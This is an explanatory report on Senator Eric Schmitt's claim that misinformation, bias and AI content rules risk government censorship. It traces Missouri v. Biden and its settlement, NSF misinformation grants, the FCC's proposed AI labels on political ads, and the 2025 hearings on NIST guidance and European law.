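# Eric Schmitt's argument that AI safety and content rules risk government censorship

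## Missouri v. Biden and what Schmitt means by censorship

Eric Schmitt is a Republican senator for Missouri and a member of the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of Congress's work on technology. Before he entered the Senate in 2023, he was Missouri's attorney general and sued the Biden administration over its dealings with social media companies. He argues that government efforts to fight misinformation or bias end up suppressing opinions the government dislikes, and he has extended that argument from social media to artificial intelligence. His known statements on AI concern misinformation standards, labels on political ads, federally funded moderation tools and political bias in chatbots. In those statements, he does not object to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

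Schmitt's argument relies on the lawsuit Missouri v. Biden and on three ideas from First Amendment law. Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to suppress speech that the government could not lawfully ban. A White House aide who threatens Facebook with new regulation unless it deletes a lawful post about vaccines is jawboning. Some writers use the word more loosely. Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* applies it to any informal effort by officials to persuade outsiders to act. Viewpoint discrimination occurs when the government treats speech differently because of the opinion it expresses, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. A city does this if it lets supporters of a new stadium rally in the park but turns opponents away. Compelled speech is a legal requirement to say something, such as a mandatory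 label or disclosure. The classic example is a public school that makes its pupils salute the flag, a practice the Supreme Court struck down in 1943.

### The lawsuit and the emails

Schmitt filed the case in 2022, and Louisiana sued alongside Missouri. Five people joined the states as plaintiffs: Jayanta Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, epidemiologists who had written against lockdowns; Aaron Kheriaty, a psychiatrist who opposed vaccine mandates; Jill Hines, a Louisiana health activist; and Jim Hoft, who owns the news site Gateway Pundit. Social media platforms had removed or demoted posts by all five. The plaintiffs accused the White House, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies of pressing Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and other platforms to suppress lawful posts.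 The posts were about COVID-19, election fraud and the laptop of Hunter Biden, the president's son.

In July 2022 the judge allowed discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. According to the Missouri Attorney General's Office, the states took sworn testimony from Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease official, and from officials at the FBI, the CDC, CISA and elsewhere. When Schmitt's successor asked for an injunction in March 2023, the states cited more than 1,400 facts.

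In *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit described the evidence at length. Much of the pressure came from White House aides. One demanded details of Facebook's internal policies at least twelve times. When Facebook left up a pundit's popular post, an official replied that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". In July 2021 President Biden said the platforms were "killing people", and a few days later an official said the White House was reviewing their legal liability. Facebook asked how to "get back to a good place" with the administration. It widened the range of false claims it removed and began taking down material from users who, by its own earlier account, had broken no rules.

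Some of the record is milder. One White House official wrote that the aim was not to remove posts expressing vaccine hesitancy, though "slowing it down seems reasonable". Platforms asked the CDC whether particular claims were true, and one explained that it could not remove certain claims until the CDC had debunked them. The FBI warned companies about Russian troll farms and also flagged domestic posts that gave the wrong polling hours. Platforms took down about half of what it flagged. CISA forwarded complaints from local election officials and told platforms whether some election claims were true.

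### From the injunction to the Supreme Court

On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is pending, in *Missouri v. Biden* (2023). He concluded that the plaintiffs would probably win their free speech claim, according to *District Court Judge Grants Preliminary Injunction in Missouri v. Biden* (Kokotakis, 2023). The order barred many agencies and officials from ten kinds of conduct. They could not meet with social media companies to urge the removal of protected speech, flag posts for that purpose, or ask afterwards what the companies had taken down. They also could not work with research groups such as the Stanford Internet Observatory to get protected speech removed. They could still warn companies about crimes, national security threats, foreign election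 interference and posts that misled voters about how to vote. Doughty declined to apply the order to several other agencies, including the Department of Commerce. That department oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, including for AI.

Schmitt, by then a senator, immediately wrote to the defendants that they "may not take any action to urge, encourage, pressure, or induce" the removal of protected content. The Office of Senator Eric Schmitt published the letter with *Senator Schmitt Sends Letter Demanding Compliance with Court Order*. His description was a fair paraphrase of the order as it stood, but the appeals court then threw out that wording.

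In September 2023, as Reason (2023) reported, three Fifth Circuit judges agreed that the White House, the Surgeon General, the CDC and the FBI had "coerced" or "significantly encouraged" the platforms, but found the injunction too broad. In October the court revised its opinion to add CISA to that list. The judges cleared Fauci's institute because they saw no clear sign that it had communicated with the platforms. They also cleared the State Department, which had only taught the platforms about foreign propaganda methods. They struck nine of the injunction's ten prohibitions. They reasoned that urging a company to do something is lawful until it crosses into coercion or "significant encouragement", and that Doughty's wording left it unclear whether the Surgeon General could publicly ask platforms to keep cigarette ads away from children. They rewrote the tenth prohibition to forbid officials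 from hinting at punishment or taking control of a platform's moderation decisions.

The Supreme Court put the order on hold while it reviewed the case, and on June 26, 2024 it reversed the Fifth Circuit 6–3. The majority decided on standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could fix. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs wanted to stop future pressure, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to a particular official's actions. They could not show this. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun suppressing the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the contacts at issue started. Hines had the strongest case for standing, but Facebook had acted against her before almost all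 of its exchanges with the White House and the CDC, and those exchanges had mostly died down by the time she sued in 2022.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought that Hines had shown enough. Howe reports that he would have gone on to rule that the White House coerced Facebook into censoring her. The majority did not answer that question, and Calvert (2024), in *Reflections on Murthy v. Missouri*, also notes that the Court declined to address the merits. So the ruling neither vindicates the Biden officials nor supports Schmitt's account. It did make such cases harder for later plaintiffs to bring. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that "backdoor censorship" had become much harder to challenge.

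### The dispute over the evidence

Schmitt gave his fullest account of the case in his opening remarks at a 2025 hearing on jawboning, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Sen. Schmitt*. He said the lawsuit uncovered "one of the largest censorship operations in American history", in which the administration worked secretly and through third parties to bully companies into suppressing viewpoints. He also said Justice Alito had called the case one of the most important First Amendment cases in American history. Alito made the narrower claim that it could be among the most important free speech cases to reach the Court "in years".

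The main objection to this reading is about cause. Nobody seriously disputes that the emails are real or that some of them are threatening in tone. But the majority found no proof that a given official's message led a given platform to restrict a given person. It said the Fifth Circuit had "glossed over complexities in the evidence" when it attributed every platform decision at least partly to the government. According to Michigan Public (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote the majority opinion, also said that the Fifth Circuit had relied on "clearly erroneous" findings of fact. Commentators took this further. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory* (2024), called the decision a blow against conspiracy theories, and an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations said Barrett dismissed the plaintiffs' claims as "no more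 than conjecture".

That last reading also goes too far. In its summary, the Court applies the phrase to the prediction that officials would cause Hines trouble again, and it accepts that the government "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices". The emails are good evidence of pressure but much weaker evidence of how many posts would have stayed up without it. On the separate question of whether the pressure was unlawful, two lower courts and three justices sided with the plaintiffs, at least in part. The other six justices did not rule on it.

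Part of the trouble is that Schmitt uses the word "censorship" for threats, requests, and decisions that companies made on their own. Every court in the case would treat threats as unlawful if proved. But he also objects to requests. The Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Senator Schmitt Introduces Legislation Aimed at Stopping the Federal Government's Collusion* (2023), from when he first introduced a bill on the subject, lists emails that include both a curt demand to remove an account and a polite note asking for help to label or remove a video. As for the companies' own decisions, he said at the hearing that "Big Tech was censoring long before Presidential jawboning," and gave examples from before Biden took office. Those examples are awkward for his lawsuit, because Barrett pointed to the platforms' earlier moderation when she doubted that the government had caused the later moderation.

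### The 2026 settlement

The case went back to Louisiana, where Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence of standing. The government's position changed on January 20, 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order declaring that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights". Two of the plaintiffs later joined the federal government, Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health and Kulldorff in the Department of Health and Human Services. On March 23, 2026, the remaining parties agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Doughty signed it, according to *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree* from the Free Speech Center at MTSU.

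The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana is narrow. For ten years, it bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening to punish Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube to get the plaintiffs' protected posts suppressed, and from directing or vetoing the companies' moderation decisions. All three may still send the companies information and say publicly that a post is wrong. The decree does not cover the White House or the FBI, though White House aides wrote the harshest emails. It covers the two states only for posts by their officials and agencies, so it does not protect ordinary Missourians.

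Schmitt called this a "massive win". The headline of his press release, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, 2026), states that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. The settlement does not conclude this. Its introduction quotes Trump's order to that effect, but the parties agreed that nobody may treat the settlement as an admission on any issue of law or fact, except where the text explicitly provides otherwise. A settlement between plaintiffs and a government that already agreed with them is also poor evidence of what an earlier government did. In May 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) settled a related suit, Berenson v. Biden.

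### Schmitt's bills

Schmitt has tried to write his view of the case into law with the COLLUDE Act, which he introduced in May 2023 and again in January 2025. It would amend Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Under the U.S. Senate's *COLLUDE Act* (2025), a service would lose that shield if it restricted "legitimate political speech" as a result of a private communication from a government body, or from an outside group acting at a government body's request. The communication would not have to contain a threat, so a confidential CDC email listing false claims could be enough if the platform acted on it and a court counted the posts as political. The bill makes exceptions for law enforcement and national security. It would also require a company to prove that Section 230 protects it before a court could dismiss the case, as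 the Congressional Research Service explains in *COLLUDE Act* (2025). The bill would therefore penalize the companies that, by Schmitt's own account, officials bullied.

Schmitt's Censorship Accountability Act, which he first introduced in July 2023 (U.S. Senate, 2023), targets the officials. The current version, the U.S. Senate's *Censorship Accountability Act* (2025), would let people sue federal executive-branch employees, except the president and vice president, who deprive them of First Amendment rights. It is modeled on the Reconstruction-era law that allows such suits against state and local employees, according to a U.S. House of Representatives committee report on the House's own *Censorship Accountability Act*. The bill would get around part of the Murthy ruling, because someone who seeks damages for a past injury does not have to show that another is likely. The plaintiff would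 still have to show that the official caused the harm, which was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case in Missouri v. Biden. Schmitt's bill and the COLLUDE Act were both still in committee in mid-2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *Censorship Accountability Act* and *COLLUDE Act* pages.

Schmitt also cosponsored the Free Speech Protection Act, which Senator Rand Paul and Representative Jim Jordan introduced in July 2023. According to the Office of Senator Rand Paul's *Dr. Paul, Chairman Jordan Fight to Protect Americans' First Amendment Rights* (2023), the bill would forbid federal employees and contractors to use their positions to censor protected speech, with severe mandatory penalties. It would also require agencies to publish regular reports on their communications with content providers and deny federal grants to any group that seeks to label news organizations as sources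 of misinformation. Paul reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and the U.S. Senate's *Free Speech Protection Act* (2025) lists Schmitt among the sponsors.

### Three kinds of AI rule

Neither of Schmitt's own bills mentions AI, but in June 2026 an ally, Representative Harriet Hageman of Wyoming, introduced a bill that would let citizens sue federal employees who coerce, or merely "encourage", an AI company to alter its system's output based on viewpoint. In *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), her office presents AI as the next place where officials will do what they did to social media.

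How well the comparison holds depends on the rule. Content rules govern what an AI system or its user may say or must disclose, such as a required label on AI-made campaign ads or a standard for limiting misinformation in a chatbot's answers. These rules are the closest to Missouri v. Biden and directly raise questions of compelled speech and viewpoint discrimination. Bias rules require developers or users of AI to find or reduce unfair treatment of groups. An employer, for example, might have to check whether its hiring software rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. That check doesn't involve anyone's opinion, but the same rule could if an agency applied it to what a chatbot says about immigration. Safety rules cover testing, reporting or preventing severe harm. One might require a developer to check before release whether its model gives usable help with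 a biological weapon. A single law or standard can contain all three kinds of rules, and an objection to its content rules does not automatically apply to the others.

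## Misinformation research grants and AI labels on political ads, 2023–2024

Schmitt came to AI fairly late. In September 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI transparency that touched on federal standards for identifying AI-generated content. Schmitt sat on the full committee but not the subcommittee. The committee's transcript, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not list him among the senators who attended or sent written questions. Ted Cruz of Texas, the full committee's senior Republican, sent a statement and questions for three of the four witnesses. Schmitt's first known comment connecting AI with censorship came five months after the hearing and concerned research grants.

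### The National Science Foundation grants

On February 6, 2024, Republican investigators on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report accusing the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research, of paying for AI tools that could censor online speech faster and on a larger scale than people could. Schmitt responded on X that the Biden administration was "addicted to censoring Americans' speech" and called Biden "the architect of the biggest censorship enterprise we've ever seen", according to NewsBusters' *Sen. Eric Schmitt Skewers Biden Admin* (2024). The quoted words do not mention AI or the NSF, but he was responding to the House report, so his charge depends on its findings.

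The money came from an NSF program on "Trust & Authenticity in Communication Systems". In 2021 the agency gave twelve teams about $750,000 each to develop their ideas, and the next year it chose six of them for another $5 million each. The College Fix reported in *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media* that the investigators concentrated on four projects that received a total of $13 million. One of the four, MIT's Search Lit, was meant to teach people to recognize misinformation, while the other three worked quite differently.

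WiseDex, a University of Michigan project, comes closest to fitting the charge of censorship. Its researchers wanted to use AI and the judgments of ordinary people to find more posts that broke social media companies' existing policies against some kinds of misinformation. A company could then attach a warning to a post or remove it. The project's video gave as its example posts calling approved COVID-19 vaccines dangerous. In a pitch to the NSF, a researcher said the service would help companies pass hard decisions to outsiders "by externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The House Judiciary Committee's *Biden's AI plan to censor you revealed* (2024), a republished New York Post article, includes that quotation. The applicants' own use of the word "censorship" gives the charge some basis. But WiseDex received only the first $750,000, and the NSF declined to fund its second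 phase. Its director, Paul Resnick, later said it was inactive, according to The Federalist's *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025).

Course Correct, a University of Wisconsin–Madison project run by journalism professor Michael Wagner, received $5.75 million. Wagner told PBS Wisconsin that his team looked for online networks sharing a possibly false claim, then checked whether at least three independent fact-checks or studies had found it untrue. If so, the team wrote an accurate message and bought ads to show it to the people who had seen the false one. Wagner told The College Fix that "our project censors exactly no one". That is accurate if the project worked as he described, since it removed nothing. People can still object to the government paying to correct citizens' views on vaccines and election integrity, the subjects the team began with,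 but that is an objection to publicly funded persuasion rather than to censorship.

Meedan, a nonprofit that makes fact-checking software, also received about $5.75 million. Its website described tools that let Asian-American and Pacific Islander users forward doubtful messages to a tipline and receive fact-checks and explanations. House investigators highlighted that Meedan had told the NSF it was using AI to monitor 750,000 blogs and media articles a day, along with data from the major social media platforms. According to The Washington Times (2024), Meedan's slides classed "undermining trust in the mainstream media" as misinformation, with the example of a complaint that the New York Times overlooked hate crimes committed by Black people against Asians. That complaint is an opinion about news coverage, which no fact-checker could simply mark true or false. This example supports Schmitt's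 worry that a campaign against falsehood will come to target viewpoints better than anything else in the published accounts.

Schmitt returned to the Meedan grant in March 2025, in a thread on X about what he called a "vast censorship enterprise". He put the grant at $5.7 million and described Meedan as "a nonprofit building surveillance tools to monitor private WhatsApp messages", as quoted in The Federalist's *Sen. Schmitt Warns Federal Censorship Complex Is 'Existential Threat'*. The figure is right, but the description is misleading because a tipline receives only the messages people choose to send it. The original sender might not know that a friend had forwarded a message, which is a fair privacy concern but isn't surveillance of private conversations. Meedan told The Federalist that its tools were opt-in, that they "only provided additional information", and that the project had ended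 in 2024.

An NSF spokesperson denied that the agency engaged in censorship or had any role in content policies, and said it was studying technologies such as deepfakes because Congress had asked it to (Washington Examiner, *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research*, 2024). Three senior Democrats on the House Science Committee called the report a "baseless partisan attack" and said the researchers had received death threats (Office of Representative Valerie Foushee, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee*, 2024).

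The denial is accurate if read narrowly. In Missouri v. Biden, officials had contacted companies about real posts and users. With the NSF grants, the New York Post, in an article otherwise friendly to the investigators, wrote that it was unclear whether any tool was finished or whether any company would adopt one. But the NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, went further when he told senators that the agency did not "engage with anybody" who regulates content. WiseDex was designed for companies that do. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship* lists another grant that complicates the denial. The NSF had given the University of Oklahoma $16,014 for software that would help public officials, such as those at the CDC, notify social media companies of misinformation. If Cruz described it correctly, this grant was closer to the conduct in Missouri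 v. Biden than the multimillion-dollar ones were.

The investigators also accused the agency of hiding the program. In February 2023 an NSF manager, Michael Pozmantier, told six universities by email that the agency was not answering people "interested in attacking our programs" and advised them to ignore such people too. A public agency shouldn't treat critical reporters that way, but this complaint is about openness and is little evidence of what the software did.

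In April 2025, under the Trump administration, the NSF said it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation that "could be used to infringe" on Americans' protected speech, and it terminated Wagner's grant. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reported that several researchers could see no reason for losing their funding except that their abstracts contained words like "censorship" or "misinformation". Eric Wustrow, an engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder who complained about the process, had a grant to study and combat internet censorship in countries such as China and Iran.

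### The spending amendment and the letter to Meta and Google

A month after the House report, Schmitt tried to restrict the government's misinformation work through a spending bill. His first draft, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), would have barred using the bill's funds to label any constitutionally protected speech by a US citizen as misinformation or disinformation. Read literally, this wording could have stopped a health official from publicly labeling a false vaccine claim as misinformation.

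The version that reached a vote on March 22, 2024 was narrower. The text in the Congressional Record's *Udall Foundation Reauthorization Act of 2023* (2024) barred federal employees from using the money to compile lists of citizens' speech labeled as misinformation. It also barred them from sending a platform such a list, or a single post, to get a citizen's speech suppressed as misinformation. The government could not fund nonprofits or foreign governments to research or maintain misinformation lists or rankings of news content. The amendment does not mention AI. The funding ban might have applied to a group like Meedan, depending on whether a court counted a collection of fact-checks as a list relating to news.

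Schmitt told the Senate that the question was whether agencies should be allowed to "coerce and collude with social media companies to censor speech online". His amendment went beyond coercion, since even a polite email about one post would have broken the rule. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, replied that the amendment would take away the government's authority to speak up about misinformation and leave Americans exposed to Vladimir Putin. This overstated the amendment's effect, because officials could still have rebutted false claims in public, and the first two restrictions protected only the speech of US citizens. A stronger objection is that a Russian troll posing as an Ohio voter looks like a US citizen until someone investigates. The Senate rejected the amendment 47–51, and all the votes in favor came from Republicans.

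That August, after the FCC dispute described below, Schmitt (2024) wrote to the chief executives of Meta and Google about free speech before the election, without mentioning AI. He asked nine questions, including how the companies moderated political speech, how they guarded against government influence, and why they had suppressed information about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. He told both executives that the suppression "must end". The letter contains no threat, but it shows an official pressing companies about their moderation decisions, which Schmitt objects to when the official wants posts taken down.

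### The fight over AI labels on political ads

Schmitt's most direct involvement with an AI rule in these years concerned political ads. In 2024 Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democratic chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposed requiring disclosure of any AI-generated content in political ads on radio and television. Stations would have had to make an on-air announcement and add a note to their records of political ads. The proposal covered broadcasters, cable operators, and satellite TV and radio providers. It left out streaming services, websites and social media, where the FCC had no authority over ads. It would not have banned AI in ads or required anyone to take an ad off the air.

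On June 6, before the commission had voted on the plan, Schmitt joined Cruz, John Thune and Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, in a letter asking Rosenworcel to drop it. Thune's office published the letter in *Thune, McConnell, Schmitt, Cruz Pan FCC Proposal to Regulate Political Speech* (2024). The senators argued that the FCC had no power to police political ads or to act as "an arbiter of true and false speech". They also said local stations had no reliable way to tell whether an ad contained AI-made images or sounds. They accused the commission of behaving like "a de facto arm of the Biden campaign", partly because the Democratic National Committee had asked another agency for rules on AI in campaign speech.

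The FCC voted 3–2 along party lines in July to seek public comment on the proposal. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, wrote that the agency could "only muddy the waters" by acting so close to an election, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024). Carr (2024) cited the senators' letter in his statement.

When the Commerce Committee met to vote on bills on July 31, Schmitt tried to block the FCC's plan by offering an amendment to one of the AI bills. He said the agency had "no legal authority at all" to control political speech and called the plan "a very dangerous road to go down". He said the committee should not empower the agency "to censor political speech just in time for the 2024 general election". Broadband Breakfast's *Rosenworcel's AI Ad Disclosure Plan Survives Senate Test* (2024) gives the fullest account of the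 exchange.

Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, answered that this was "a hair-on-fire moment". She said that with no set rules on AI in place, the last thing Congress should do was take authority away from the FCC or the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. Schmitt replied that the FEC itself had said the FCC lacked the authority. Klobuchar argued that the matter was urgent but, in the reported exchange, did not explain the source of the FCC's authority.

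Rosenworcel said the FCC had required disclosures since the 1930s and had ample authority to do so, according to Shepardson's *US Senate committee rejects effort to bar AI disclosure rules* (2024). Her office also sent out a fact sheet during the committee's debate. In it, she said the aim was to let voters make informed choices without censoring content, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Political Advertising AI Comment Period Opens For FCC*.

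The committee rejected Schmitt's amendment 14–12 on party lines. The same day, Klobuchar asked the full Senate for unanimous consent to pass two of her own bills on AI in political ads, but Radio Ink reported that the request failed. Two other Republicans, Mike Lee and Cynthia Lummis, were promoting a separate bill to stop the FCC.

The plan was unlikely to affect the 2024 election. Public comment ran until mid-October, and the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, said the FCC could not finish a rule before November. The election led to Carr becoming FCC chairman in January 2025, which left the proposal with little prospect of adoption.

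### Did the FCC lack authority, and is a label censorship?

When Schmitt said that the FCC had no authority "to censor political speech", he combined two claims, that the agency lacked the authority to act and that its action would be censorship. They need separate answers because an agency can exceed its powers without censoring anyone, and a law that Congress plainly authorized can still violate the First Amendment.

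The claim about authority is the stronger one. Rosenworcel relied on the Communications Act of 1934 and the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. The senators pointed out that the 2002 law only requires stations to keep records of requests to buy political airtime. Requiring a note about AI in a station's files is reasonably close to that. Requiring an on-air announcement goes much further, and for that Rosenworcel needed the older law's broad language about the public interest, which the senators called "amorphous". The FCC's history of disclosure rules supported her, but a month earlier the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

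No court ruled on the matter, because there was never a final rule to challenge. Schmitt's claim of "no legal authority at all" was therefore stronger than the law supported, though a judge might well have agreed with him about the on-air announcement. He also overstated his best evidence, a June letter in which FEC chairman Sean Cooksey argued that the power to require disclaimers on political ads belonged to the FEC. Schmitt said the FEC had "come out and said" this, but the commission had made no such statement as a body.

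The censorship claim is weaker. Every ad could still have run with only a notice added, and the requirement applied to both parties and all opinions, so on its face it wasn't viewpoint discrimination. The better First Amendment objection is compelled speech, and the June letter comes close to it when it says that the 2002 law gives the FCC no power "to compel certain messages". But political ads already carry compelled statements about who paid for them. In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), which also freed corporations to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld such requirements because they do not prevent anyone from speaking. An AI label differs from a sponsor's name, and a court might ask whether it misleads, since a notice could make a truthful ad sound fake if the campaign used AI only to clean up background noise.

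Labels could also suppress speech indirectly. A station that can't tell whether an outside group's ad contains AI-generated content might refuse the ad rather than risk a penalty for guessing wrong. That would depend on how much checking the final rule required and whether stations could rely on the advertiser's word. This risk was a good reason to write the rule carefully, but it doesn't make disclosure the same as censorship.

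The senators' most practical objection, which was unrelated to censorship, was that the same ad could carry a notice on television but not online. A viewer might then take the missing notice as a sign that the online version was genuine. S&P Global's *US broadcasters mull impact to political ads from FCC's AI effort* (2024) described the internet as the main way AI-generated ads spread.

### Cruz's amendment on AI and equity

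At the same July 31 session, Cruz attached a broader amendment on bias rules, easily mistaken for Schmitt's, to the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. The bill would have formally established the AI Safety Institute, the unit of the standards agency NIST that tests advanced AI models. According to Transformer, the amendment would have required the president to prohibit federal agencies from issuing rules or guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments", which check whether a system treats some groups worse than others, even unintentionally.

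Cruz's amendment left the testing institute in the bill, but he was skeptical of the case for safety rules. In his opening remarks, he called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical" and accused AI companies of asking the government to save them from themselves. The committee approved the amended bill by voice vote, according to Hill Heat (2024), so there is no record of how Schmitt or any other member voted on its passage.

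## NIST standards, European rules and Google's Gemini, 2025

In 2025 Schmitt turned to AI systems and what they tell their users. He raised the subject at three Senate hearings that year and chaired a fourth on government censorship. By then Republicans controlled the Senate and Donald Trump was president, so the officials Schmitt had accused in Missouri v. Biden were out of office. He now criticized voluntary guidance left over from the Biden years, European law, and Google.

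### The May hearing

On May 8, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned four technology executives about keeping the United States ahead of China in AI. The committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that Schmitt spent much of his time on competition. He asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman complained about delay, saying OpenAI had a running joke about announcing a great new thing "not available in the EU" because a model had to go through a long process there before release.

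Schmitt then asked Michael Intrator, whose company CoreWeave runs data centers for AI developers, about censorship. He said people in Europe were "being arrested for things that they say online" and that he worried about AI "somehow policing" misinformation, a word he put in spoken quotation marks. He added that "even in NIST's most recent voluntary standards" the spread of misinformation was one of the risks to look out for. He said the answer to speech you disagree with is more speech, and asked how the United States could avoid Europe's mistakes.

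Intrator said it was difficult to invest where each country has its own rules. Schmitt interrupted to say he was "talking about content now", and Intrator replied that CoreWeave mostly worked below the level of content. Altman answered instead, agreeing that jailing people for what they say online was not American. But he said that "AI is quite different than social media", because people use it one on one, and that it was "a little bit dangerous" to discuss the two in the same way. He said OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom, with some guardrails and "very wide bounds".

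Altman had an obvious interest in keeping his product out of the fight over social media, but the distinction matters for Schmitt's argument. In Missouri v. Biden, officials wanted platforms to take down posts by particular people. If officials pressed a company to stop its chatbot from repeating a claim about vaccines, nobody's post would be removed, and a court would have to decide whether the government had suppressed the company's speech or interfered with the user's right to receive information. The comparison with social media is therefore loose, but the danger isn't necessarily smaller. Altman told the committee that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. An official who quietly persuaded a few companies to change how their models discuss vaccines could affect more people than one who got a few hundred posts removed, and the change would be harder to notice.

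Schmitt ran out of time and said there were many more questions to follow up on. The record's appendix contains written questions to Altman from nine senators, but none from Schmitt to any witness.

Schmitt also did not take up the dispute over safety rules at the May hearing. Altman said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Asked about having NIST set AI standards, Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can ..." Both remarks are in Lima-Strong's (2025) summary of the hearing in *Transcript*. Schmitt mentioned NIST only in connection with misinformation.

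### Misinformation in the NIST guidance

Schmitt didn't name the document, but he almost certainly meant NIST AI 600-1, the guidance on generative AI that the agency published in July 2024 under an order from President Biden. It accompanies NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework and covers twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, loss of privacy, harmful bias, and "information integrity", the heading that covers misinformation. NIST warns that generative AI makes it easy to produce content that blurs fact and fiction, by accident or in a deliberate campaign. It cites a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online and briefly moved the stock market.

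Schmitt therefore described the guidance accurately. Most of what it suggests under this heading is technical and doesn't require a view on politics, such as keeping records of where data came from and comparing a model's answers with known facts. It also recommends filters to stop a model from producing several kinds of content, including false, illegal and violent content, which comes closer to what he fears. The guidance doesn't specify who decides what is false. That hardly matters for an invented court case, but it matters a great deal for the origin of COVID-19. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made, and it reversed that policy in May.

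The example's larger weakness is that no company has to follow the guidance. NIST does not regulate AI developers and cannot fine them. Voluntary guidance can still gain legal force if others rely on it, as when Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a legal defense to companies that followed NIST's framework. That is a good reason to watch how officials use such documents, but it doesn't show that anyone used this one to suppress an opinion, and Schmitt offered no evidence of that at the hearing.

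The Trump administration acted on the complaint anyway. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework. The plan also supported federal testing of advanced models for national security risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The administration shared Schmitt's dislike of misinformation standards and evidently thought it could drop them while keeping the safety tests.

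### The European comparison

Schmitt was more specific about Europe when he chaired a hearing on jawboning on October 8. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Shut Your App* (2026), he opened with a passage from the novel *Dune* about men who hand their thinking over to machines and are then enslaved by other men with machines. He said the West was on this path to "thought crime enslavement". As evidence, he said that 30 Britons a day are arrested for speech-related offenses and that the European Union's Digital Services Act "is creating a censorship regime that would make Communist China blush".

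The British figure has a real basis. In his written statement for the same hearing, Cruz cited a Times of London figure of more than 12,000 arrests a year, or about 33 a day. The newspaper used police custody data for offenses under two laws, from 1988 and 2003, against sending grossly offensive, indecent or menacing messages. Those laws cover insults and tasteless jokes that the First Amendment would protect, but also death threats, which American law punishes too, and the total does not separate the two. Courts convict far fewer people than the police arrest. Neither law concerns AI, and Britain is no longer in the EU, so the arrests are not evidence of the Digital Services Act's effects.

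That act, by contrast, mostly leaves it to other European and national laws to define illegal content. Platforms must give people a way to report such content, explain their removals and let users appeal. Services with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. Schmitt has a point about this last duty, because a company may remove lawful posts to avoid such a fine, and the pressure to do so would come from a regulator. But the act also lists harm to freedom of expression among the risks that companies must reduce. The comparison with China is wrong, because China's rules for generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values" and the European act contains nothing similar.

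In May, the executives described different problems in Europe. Altman objected to slow approval of new models, and Intrator objected to differing national rules. These objections concern the burden of regulation and could be correct even if European rules caused no censorship.

### The moratorium vote

The United States was developing its own patchwork of state AI laws. In mid-2025 Cruz tried to use the Republican budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Some Republicans objected because they valued their own states' AI laws, and others because the plan put popular internet grants at risk (Axios, 2025). Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a weaker version with Cruz, then abandoned it and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium.

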